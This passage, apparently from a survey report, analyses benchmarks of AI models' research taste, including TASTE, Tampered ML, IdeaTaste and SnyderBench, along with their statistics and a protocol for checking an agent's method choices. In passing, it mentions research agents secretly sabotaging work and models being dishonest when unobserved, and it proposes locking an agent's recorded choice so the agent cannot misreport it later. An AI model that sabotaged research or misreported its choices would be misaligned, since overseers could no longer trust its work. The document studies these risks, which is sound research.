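3. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (as good as a full-time researcher's). Four of them scored each proposal, working alone, and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question.
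4. The four then split into two pairs. The members of each pair discussed their disagreements, and each person revised their own scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a pair if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in 21 to 40 pairs each. After limiting every proposal to ten appearances, they had 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

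The correct answer for a pair is the preference of that one confident researcher. TASTE estimates human accuracy as how often another expert would agree with that answer, using scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Those scores matched it 77% of the time across 85 pairs, excluding seven ties.

The estimate may be slightly too low. When two proposals answered different questions, it often relied on comparing one person's score for the first with another's score for the second, and people use a five-point scale differently. According to Baig and colleagues' summary, agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

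### Why experts disagreed

Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched that of someone in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
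| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only when combined with the confidence ratings, perhaps because people who still felt sure after hearing objections had better reasons. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±12 points, and some of the rise from 59% could be chance. Requiring a gap of two points between the scores raised agreement further, to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, but left only 18 comparisons.

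Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disputes by their main cause. About a third arose from problems that a conversation can clear up: someone had misread the proposal, both researchers had found it confusing, or one did not know of earlier work. In another 44%, the researchers could disagree even if they understood each other, because they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

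Disagreement limits what a benchmark of opinions can measure. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to p = 62%, 68% to p = 80%, and 77% to p = 87%. On these assumptions, about 13% of TASTE's labels would be wrong, so a perfect judge would score only about 87%. If the researchers shared a mistaken belief, they would agree more often without being right more often, and the true value of p would be lower.

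The same problem made another of the team's experiments uninformative. Researchers compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, this time without discussion or confidence ratings, and each kind won about half the time. The proposals may have been equally good, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one kind had been clearly better.

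### The models' scores and the sampling error

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest being Claude Opus 5. Each model read two proposals and the researchers' scoring guide, then estimated the probability that the labelling researcher had scored the first proposal higher. The team averaged the estimates over both orders of presentation. Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

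A model that guesses has a 50% chance of getting each pair right. Over 92 pairs, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, each way, so a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored just above this range and every other model scored within it. The real uncertainty is greater because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

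Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 got. The same effect makes the winner of an AutoML search look better than it is.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at its low reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. It also got 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions right, although selecting the subset where it did better overstates its accuracy. But other models' scores moved by similar amounts when only the instructions changed. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when the prompt asked for its own judgment instead of a prediction of the researcher's judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, also reached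 62% with that prompt.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is larger than chance would usually produce. Errors in the labels do not explain it, because Fable 5 got only 64% right on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the label. But the size of the gap depends on a few proposals. Without the four that appear most often, the researchers' figure is about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%, and the 52 remaining pairs are too few to confirm that 8-point difference. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches that person's taste.

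### Position bias and too much attention to the question

Position bias affected some models far more than others. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the estimated probability by an average of 25 points for the worst model and about 4 points for Fable 5. Fable 5's answers varied at least as much when it was given the same order twice. Models with more position bias tended to be less accurate, even though the scores average over both orders.

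The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question. According to the scoring guide, every proposal did this well enough, and judges should consider the idea itself. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. With the question visible, Opus 5 chose the proposal the researchers preferred in only 22% of the 18 same-question pairs. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

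This could matter in practice because research managers often make imperfect requests. If the team in the deception example asked for ways to reduce false claims about testing code, a model with this habit might prefer a proposal that does exactly that over one that tests whether the model being studied is honest when it doesn't expect to be checked.

The models seemed to recognise novelty, which mattered to the researchers, but did not use it in their own preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no relation to most of the models' own preferences. Those followed the models' ratings of importance, which correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23).

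Showing the models examples of the researchers' past scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Some models used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. That might help predict the researcher's scores, but it is a poor substitute for judging the research.

### Did discussion give the researchers an unfair advantage?

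In an online discussion of TASTE, a commenter objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments with each other and the models could not. The researchers' agreement was clearly above chance only after they had talked, so the comparison might show the value of discussion more than a weakness in the models.

A member of the team accepted both facts but replied that the fair equivalent for a model is more reasoning time, which a capable model should use more efficiently than a staged debate. They agreed, though, that it would be more accurate to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

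The team's data give the objection some support. Among preferences that met the same requirements for confidence and score gap, agreement on proposals from different questions was 59% before discussion and 79% after. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, so neither can be compared directly with a model's score, but the 59% figure suggests that a researcher working alone might not have beaten Fable 5 by much. The team did not test whether models would also benefit from discussion.

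The researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal (90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15), and the models worked from the text alone. TASTE therefore compares first impressions, whereas a laboratory choosing a project that will last months would normally look more carefully.

### How Tampered ML plants a flaw

Ebadian and colleagues avoided relying on preferences by making one of the two options worse on purpose. Language models did most of the construction:

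1. One model picked suitable papers from those that three leading machine learning conferences had selected for talks or singled out as especially good. The final benchmark draws on 981 papers from 2024 to 2026.
2. Opus 4.6 listed the facts about one central experiment in each paper, including its data, measures and comparisons, and marked anything the paper left out as unspecified. It then turned the list into a proposal. Several automatic checkers compared the list with the paper and the proposal with the list.
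3. Opus 4.6 planned a flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to introduce it. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes 2% of them.
4. Further checks rejected a pair if the edit matched another version of the experiment in the paper, if one experiment could satisfy both descriptions, if a reader would need the paper to find the flaw, or if odd wording gave it away.
5. The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models had already judged correctly in both orders. This left 1,858 pairs.

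The original design can have flaws, as long as it is sounder than the copy in the respect that the edit changed.

### The kinds of flaw

Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight categories. One of these, confounded comparisons, makes up 20.5% of the benchmark. In a confounded comparison, something else changes along with the thing under test. In the deception example, if the team gave the honest conversations twice as much training time as the unrelated ones, it could not tell whether honesty training or extra training had reduced the false claims.

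A measurement mismatch occurs when a number is computed correctly but does not measure what the team concludes from it. For example, a team might count false statements per 1,000 answers to show that the model's statements have become more reliable.

Data leakage, which can also mislead an AutoML search, accounts for 2.8% of the pairs. In the practice item Ebadian and colleagues gave their human reviewers, the flawed design tuned its settings directly on the test data. The item also included a phrase about following established best practices, which sounded rigorous but did not change the design.

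Other categories include unfair comparisons, where one method gets more tuning or information than its rival, and experiments that remove the situation where a method would be useful. Some designs rely on a theorem whose conditions they no longer meet. Another category is circular evaluation, which was also David Africa's complaint about the Princeton agent's word counts.

### Results in both orders

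The model receives the research question and the two designs and chooses the sounder one. It gets credit only if it is right with the designs shown in both orders, as in Wen and colleagues' test with pairs of published ideas. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always picking the first design scores zero.

Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the 1,714 pairs it judged, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. Opus 4.6, which had planted the flaws, scored only 43%.

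Most of Opus 4.6's errors came from position bias. It chose the sound design in only one of the two orders on 871 pairs (47%), and in neither order on about a tenth. Opus 4.7 read Opus 4.6's reasoning for the correct verdict on each of those 871 pairs and found that it had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them. Opus 4.6 could therefore explain what was wrong with a design and still choose it when the order changed. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how a model judges the sound one.

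Models also did better when the prompt directed them towards errors. On 896 harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and improved further when told the type of flaw. Giving them separate reviews of each design, with problems sorted by severity, also helped, even when they weren't told that a design had been tampered with. The models often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it when asked only which design was sounder.

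A laboratory would rarely have a sound copy of a flawed proposal for comparison. To test this more realistic case, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design alone, from 0 to 100, and counted how often the original scored higher than the flawed version. Opus 5 again did best, but its rate was only 68.8%, where chance is 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than when it saw the designs side by side.

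### How easy items and bad labels affect the scores

Removing the easy pairs lowers every model's score even though the models have not changed. Suppose a benchmark starts with 3,000 pairs and a model judges 2,550 of them correctly, or 85%. If the researchers remove 1,100 easy pairs, all of which the model had judged correctly, its score falls to 1,450 out of 1,900, or 76%. Tampered ML is therefore useful for comparing models, but its scores do not estimate what share of flaws a model would catch in ordinary proposals. Models used in the filtering are also at a disadvantage, because the pairs they had judged correctly were more likely to be removed.

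Some of the remaining labels are wrong. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. The reviewers chose the better design, then learned the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 of the 210 pairs. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had missed, so the researchers weighted the results to match the whole benchmark and estimated that 86% of its pairs are valid (95% interval 81% to 91%).

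Unsound labels are concentrated among the hardest pairs. Reviewers accepted 93% of the pairs that three strong models had all judged correctly, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually saw the edit as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are defensible choices. If a perfect judge agreed with half of the unsound labels by chance, it would score about 93%, so Opus 5's score of 77.9% is closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

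The estimate of 86% may be too high, because reviewers read an explanation of the flaw before they judged it. Before reading it, they picked the original design in 59% of cases and the tampered one in 35%, and called the rest unclear. Of the 73 pairs where they first preferred the tampered design, they later accepted 46 as valid. After reading the explanation, they may have noticed something they had missed, or been persuaded by a weak objection. The sample was deliberately difficult, so the 59% is not a fair measure of human ability, but these flaws were evidently not obvious to people either.

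### The reasons models gave for choosing flawed designs

Ebadian and colleagues also read the reasoning of models that had picked the tampered design and found that some mistook detail for rigour. In one example, the tampered design used image captions containing information the method was not supposed to have. The model noticed this "minor supervision leak" but preferred the design because it disclosed the leak, while the other design left its procedure unspecified. Disclosing a leak helps readers find it but does not make the result reliable.

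Others chose a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. Some repeated the tampered proposal's justification for its flaw. In another case, a model picked the tampered version because it seemed to match the original paper, which the model had recalled incorrectly.

One model gave contradictory answers about whether to leave failed runs out of a win rate. Suppose a method wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and fails to finish another 30. Its win rate is 40% if failures count and 57% if they do not, so leaving them out can make an unreliable method look good. The model wrote that the exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original design came first, but called it a perfect solution when the order was reversed.

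Models also found faults in both designs without identifying which mattered most. Similarly, the Princeton agents gave minor and fundamental criticisms of their papers about equal weight. Ebadian and colleagues do not report how common each kind of faulty reasoning was, and a model's written reasons may not be what determined its choice.

### Why models did better on planted flaws than on proposals

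The headline scores for TASTE and Tampered ML use different rules, but Tampered ML also has a score that counts each order separately. Chance on that score is 50%, as in TASTE. Opus 5 was right nearly nine times out of ten on it, compared with about half the time on TASTE.

An obvious explanation is that whether a design contains a planted flaw usually has a right answer, while which of two proposals is better may not. A design that tunes its settings on the test data will produce results that are too optimistic. A preference between proposals depends partly on predictions about experiments nobody has run and partly on how much someone values novelty or importance, the two largest sources of disagreement among TASTE's researchers. Later publications offer an imperfect external reference for these judgments.

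The tasks also require different knowledge. Textbooks and peer reviews often explain leakage and confounding, so models have had many chances to learn about them. Judging which safety question is worth four months of work requires knowing what others have already tried and what future AI systems will be like, and much less has been written about that.

The pairing also makes Tampered ML easier. Its two designs are almost identical, so a model can find the one difference and judge only that, while TASTE's proposals can differ in their question, approach and expected result. Opus 5 lost much of its advantage when it had to score Tampered ML's designs one at a time.

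Claude models both planted the flaws and ran most of the checks on them. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to include the kinds of mistakes these models don't recognise, so later Claude models could score well and still miss such mistakes in a real proposal.

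## Matching the choices of human researchers: IdeaTaste and SnyderBench

The researchers who labelled TASTE's proposals often disagreed about which was better. Published papers are another point of comparison. Researchers choose one question and one method out of many for a paper and usually spend months on them, so the paper is stronger evidence of their judgment than a quick score.

Two studies from November 2026 compare models' proposals with published work. IdeaTaste measures how closely the proposals resemble papers later published in a field, and concludes that models are weak mainly at choosing approaches. SnyderBench has graders choose between the proposals and the papers of a leading political scientist, and concludes that models are weak at choosing questions.

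### How IdeaTaste compares proposals with papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. For each area, they collected between 30,000 and 95,000 papers from before 2026. Agents built on six language models searched the titles and abstracts, and each agent had 20 steps to produce one proposal. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

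Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the proposals were to the papers, both in the literature they cited and in their ideas. Suppose a 2026 paper cites 20 of the collected papers, and the proposal with the most similar reading list also cites 20, eight of them the same. The two lists contain 32 different papers, so their similarity is 8/32, or 25%. The researchers averaged the similarity of every paper to its closest proposal, then of every proposal to its closest paper, and combined the two averages so that the score is high only if both are. If all the agents copied one paper's reading list, the second average would be high and the first low.

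To compare ideas, one language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another judges, for each heading, whether any of the five proposals most similar to the paper agrees with it. Agreement counts for more under headings where papers seldom agree. If half of the human papers share their motivation with another human paper, a quarter their problem, one in 16 their approach and one in 32 their plan, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 5 (the number of times you halve 100% to reach each share). If nearly all papers share their type of contribution, its weight is close to zero. Proposals that match the 2026 paper only on its problem and motivation then cover (2 + 1)/12 of it, or 25%.

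Even human papers don't resemble one another much. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other, the scores averaged about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas, which they call the human level. The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either measure.

Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. In the main tests, a group of agents wrote 300 proposals, while the largest field had 5,188 papers, so a human paper had many more chances to closely match another. People writing in August 2026 could also have read papers from that spring, which the agents could not see. But the number of proposals explains only some of the gap. When the team had two models write as many proposals as the field had papers, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

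Giving the agents more information didn't help them match the human papers much better either. Some agents received a topic, some received a map of the field's most common tasks and methods, and some could read earlier agents' proposals. This did change how varied their reading was.

### Problems and approaches

The agents matched the human papers' problems much more often than their approaches. The table shows the published figures for two of the models, averaged over all four areas and four ways of informing the agents.

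| Share of 2026 papers matched on | By other 2026 papers | By Llama 4 Scout | By DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Human papers agree on approaches much less often than on problems, as the first column shows, because an approach is more specific. This qualifies Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that models find a field's directions much more easily than its concrete approaches. Llama 4 Scout reached 26% of the human level on problems and 31% on approaches, so it was no worse at approaches by that measure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did get worse, from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on plans.

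Another test by the team supports their conclusion more directly. They labelled each document in automated research with the task it addresses and the method it uses. DeepSeek agents that had topics and could read one another's work covered about half of the human papers' combinations of task and method, counting common combinations more heavily. They covered about twice as much as agents with no guidance but matched barely more ideas.

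One example concerns "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only some of their parts, called experts, for each word. Loading an expert from slow memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that picks the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B identified the same problem but proposed software that would predict which experts the model needed and load them early, without changing the model. This counts as a miss on approach, although nobody has tested which solution works better.

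### Were the unmatched proposals overlooked opportunities?

A proposal without a counterpart could be a poor idea, or a good one that nobody had pursued. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 people with reviewing experience to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals and half of the papers had a counterpart. Each document got two reviews, and the table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

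| Criterion | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 60.4 | 58.7 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |

The reviewers rated unmatched proposals the least likely to succeed, and the team concludes that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is modest, because unmatched proposals scored only 7.6 points below matched ones on expected success, less than a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same.

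The reviewers also guessed the source of most proposals, labelling 86% of them as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Reviewers who suspect that an AI wrote something may mark it down. They also saw each document's abstract, and a published paper's abstract usually mentions results, which makes success look more likely.

Averages are also a poor guide to the best unmatched proposals, which matter most to a laboratory looking for new ideas. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and thought it was a human paper. An unmatched published paper on whether research agents secretly sabotage their work got 25 from a reviewer who thought an AI had written it.

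The reviews also show that matching is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but averaged 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5, and scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Zhong and colleagues say that their benchmark measures whether models predict a community's choices, and that a high match does not by itself mean better research.

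### SnyderBench

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked people to judge quality directly. They used James Snyder, a prominent political economist who was Hall's doctoral adviser, as the human standard. They had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave each model summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste and ran it 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

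The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. The candidates were chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well. Graders compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

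Older models usually lost on design, and GPT-4 won only 9% of its comparisons. The older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, but this comparison cannot separate the policy's effects from other differences between the states. Almost all models released from January 2026 onward beat Snyder's designs. They had begun looking for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates comparable groups. For example, if one candidate wins an election by ten votes and another loses by ten, their districts are probably similar in other ways.

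The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's designs beat Snyder's 93% of the time. Anthropic's newest models also beat Snyder on design, by somewhat less. On the value of the question, no OpenAI model and no model from before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons. Only Fable 5.1 clearly did better than Snyder on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models.

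The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were valuable. Hall and Myers therefore suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be defined clearly enough for a model to aim at. People may also value a question partly because a person thought of it.

Disagreement among graders would not by itself make most models lose, though, because random verdicts move every score towards 50%. Suppose graders with a shared standard would prefer a model's question in 20% of pairs, but half of the verdicts are effectively random. The model would then score 35%. If the graders would prefer its question in 80% of pairs, it would score 65%. So if most models score clearly below 50%, at least some graders, human or AI, probably shared a preference for Snyder's questions.

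The choice of papers may have created part of that preference. Highly cited papers are the ones other researchers found most interesting, so the models' questions were compared with some of the field's most successful. The models may have had an advantage on design, because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and Snyder had to find real data and complete each study, whereas a model can propose a natural experiment without checking whether usable records exist. There is reason to be cautious about designs that haven't been carried out, since in an earlier study by Si and colleagues, models' ideas lost more of their appeal than human ideas once researchers executed them.

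### Do the two studies disagree?

The two conclusions appear to conflict largely because the studies measured different things. IdeaTaste scores a model's approaches by how well they match those in the published papers, so a design better than Snyder's would count as a miss. For problems, IdeaTaste requires only that one of many proposals address the same problem as a paper, while SnyderBench requires each proposal's question to seem more valuable than that of a well-known study. A model could raise most of a field's familiar problems without being able to tell which matters most.

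A difference remains even when people judge quality in both studies. IdeaTaste's reviewers rated the proposals 20 points lower than the papers on expected success and 11 points lower on soundness. The gap was smallest, at 9 points, on contribution, the criterion closest to the value of the question.

The choice of models probably explains a good part of this. Zhong and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive models, and Llama 4 Scout pulled the averages down. Without it, the gap is 6 points on soundness, 3 on contribution and 17 on expected success. Older models also did badly on design in SnyderBench. The strong results there came from the leading models of 2026, none of which IdeaTaste included.

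The choice of judge matters less for designs than for questions. Human and AI graders both preferred the new models' designs to Snyder's, so AI graders' bias towards AI writing can't fully explain this preference. The result for questions is less certain because the human graders disagreed.

The difference in field may also contribute. Social scientists have a well-documented set of designs for separating cause from effect, and an expert can often tell on paper whether a design does so. In machine learning, a sensible approach may not work, and often nobody knows until someone runs it. Neither study can separate the effect of the field from other factors, because the two share no method of comparison and almost no models. Asking the same models SnyderBench's two questions about machine learning papers would test this with fairly few resources.

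### Anthropic's comparison of next steps

Models did better in Anthropic's comparison of next steps, where the company's best model beat the researcher 64% of the time by April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, explains how the company picked the moments to compare, and this selection favoured the models.

The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took the work off course. Different Claude models read the session up to each of these points and said what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

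Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it chose the moments knowing that the human decision could be improved. In a footnote, it reports that when it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

How often a model would win overall depends on how common each kind of decision is. If one decision in five is a detour, and the model wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on all other decisions, it would win 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%, or about 29% of the time. For it to win half of all comparisons, about 68% of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. These estimates are rough because the 20% describes the models in general, not just the best one, and many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong.

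Hindsight probably affected both figures, because the judge had information about where the researcher's step led but had to predict the result of the model's step. It compared a known failure with a plausible alternative at detours, and a known success with an untested idea at strong moments. The second test does show that the judge did not simply favor Claude's suggestions.

The rise from 51% in November 2025 to 64% is more informative than either number alone because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that models are getting better at spotting a good alternative when a researcher is about to go wrong. An assistant could be useful for this even if it made worse choices than the researcher on most other occasions.

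### Choosing a project's next direction

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, examined the larger decision of what to study once a project has its first results. They used 19 recent machine learning papers whose authors recommended directions for future work. Eight models read each project's goal, hypotheses and main results, then chose between a direction the authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders.

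The models chose the authors' direction in both orders on 45% to 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They chose the other direction both times on 15% to 36% of pairs. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction, so these preferences were not specific to one model. They often favoured scaling a method up or testing it more widely. When Trehan and Chopra asked the models to predict the authors' choice instead of giving their own preference, most of these choices stayed the same.

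Ten people tried 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction in 61% of their answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so their score is not comparable with the models' scores, which required picking that direction in both orders. If each order were counted separately, the best model would have scored about 75% on the full set. That doesn't mean it has better judgment than the participants, who saw fewer pairs and had not worked on the projects.

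Always picking the direction closer in wording and topic to the project description would have matched the authors' choice in 80% of the pairs, more often than any model did. This rule requires no understanding of the research. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as the correct answer and describe their results as a profile of the models' preferences.

### Judges trained on journal decisions and citations

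If models don't share a field's preferences by default, developers can train them on the field's publication record. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models separately for eight fields to read a short pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal had published the work. The best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Leading models without this training averaged about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

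For management research, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Individually, these experts picked the right tier 36% of the time. The table compares their majority vote with two models on this task. It also shows how the models did on a simpler task, picking the better of two pitches.

| Judge (management research) | Correct tier out of four | Better of two pitches |
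|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Majority vote of experts, without ties | 41.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on journal tiers | 55.0% | 84.3% |

The second column shows that untrained models were much better at picking the better pitch than their tier scores suggest. GPT-4.1 did so 76% of the time before the training. The untrained models could often tell which pitch had appeared in the better journal, but they didn't know where a field draws the line between tiers, and many were too generous. Six of the 11 leading models never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Much of the improvement from training therefore came from calibrating the models to the field's standards.

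Some of the skill also depended on wording. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, a small trained model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Standards also change over time. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers and predicted the top tier about 50% too often. The same model trained on newer decisions scored 58.3%.

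None of this tests the choice of method, because the team removed the methods and results from the pitches, leaving only the question and the theory. A model trained to judge such pitches might help an editor sort submissions, but it could not assess whether a study's comparison was sound.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses citations as the training signal. A model called Scientific Judge learns from citations to pick the better of two papers, and a second model, Scientific Thinker, then learns to propose ideas that fit those judgments. Scientific Thinker is therefore trained on predictions of citations, which measure a paper's popularity and only indirectly its quality. If Scientific Judge overrates a fashionable topic, the training rewards Scientific Thinker for proposing more ideas about it.

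Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige. Trehan and Chopra make a similar objection to journal decisions. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest and found leading models quite bad at it, but its developers also suspect that citations are a flawed stand-in for taste.

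### How likeness rewards fashion

A measure based on the published record gives credit for common choices, whatever made them common. Many researchers may choose an approach because it works, but also because a new dataset makes it easy, funders like it or a famous laboratory has just used it. The record also leaves out most projects that people tried and abandoned. It is reasonable that a model gets no credit for proposing one of those, but it also gets none for proposing a good idea that nobody has thought of.

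This happens in IdeaTaste because its idea score is an average over human papers. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, 200 of which use the same approach. A few proposals with that approach could match all 200 papers on approach. A proposal whose approach appears in only one paper can match one at most, and a proposal with a new approach matches none, however well it would work. The extra weight for rare agreement doesn't correct this, because that weight depends on the heading and not on how popular the particular approach is.

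In the deception example, suppose most published teams count false claims before and after training, and few test whether the model stays honest when it has no reason to expect a check. An agent that proposed the more important test would appear to have worse taste than one that proposed the usual count, because its choice would match fewer papers. Human researchers' choices also depend on how much time and money they have. An agent team that can try 150 training methods in two days may have good reason to choose differently from a researcher who can try three.

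A model can also score higher because it saw the researchers' choices in training. In a LessWrong discussion of *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a test based on safety papers with parts hidden, a commenter pointed out that most of the papers predated the models' training cutoffs. Fable could recall specific details of the commenter's paper. The test's developer acknowledged reporting the wrong cutoff dates. Such leakage doesn't seem to have had much effect in IdeaTaste, where the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas and the four newer ones reached only 14%.

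Researchers can avoid rewarding imitation by using a human paper to set the level of performance agents should reach, without requiring them to use its method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked agents to find a training technique that improves a model as much as the technique in a recent paper the agents had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but agents could get full credit for any approach that worked as well. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This first version used only one paper, and the approach works only for tasks that can be graded by their outcome.

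## How to check an AI's choice of method

If the result can be measured, people can test an agent's choices by running some of the options it rejected and seeing whether they do worse. Choices about how to analyse data need a different check, because a larger effect or a more significant result does not make an analysis better. If the result can't be measured, checking the choice depends on the judgment of people or other models.

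### Comparing a choice with the rejected options

For choices with a measurable result, the check has six steps:

1. Before any option runs, the agent records its options, its choice and a forecast of the result in a file that it cannot change later.
2. The team names a default, such as the method it would have used without the agent.
3. A random number generator picks one of the rejected options.
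4. A separate programmer or coding agent carries out the chosen option, the default and the randomly picked option. Each gets the same budget, and the programmer does not know which is which.
5. The team scores all three on a held-out test.
6. The team repeats the comparison on a new dataset or model.

The rTaste study by Kanke, which ran every option, is a working example of several of these steps.

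Recording the agent's choice early stops it from later presenting whichever option won as its first choice. Having the agent forecast the results helps separate judgment from luck, because an agent that picks winners but cannot predict their results may not know why they win. Equal budgets matter because extra tuning can make almost any option look better.

The rival method has to be drawn at random because a person choosing it might pick one that is easy to beat. Even a random draw is a weak test if the agent padded its list with poor options. Adding an option from a colleague or a different model helps to detect such padding.

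A held-out test can't reveal harm that it doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten alignment failures, note that they did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also tested the models' general abilities in only three areas, so the methods may have damaged abilities in other areas.

### A worked example with invented numbers

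Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions about how to train a model, choosing from five options each time. Testing every option would take 250 runs. For each decision, the team instead tests the agent's choice and one rejected option picked at random, which takes 100 runs in total. Each trained model is then scored from 0 to 100 on a held-out test.

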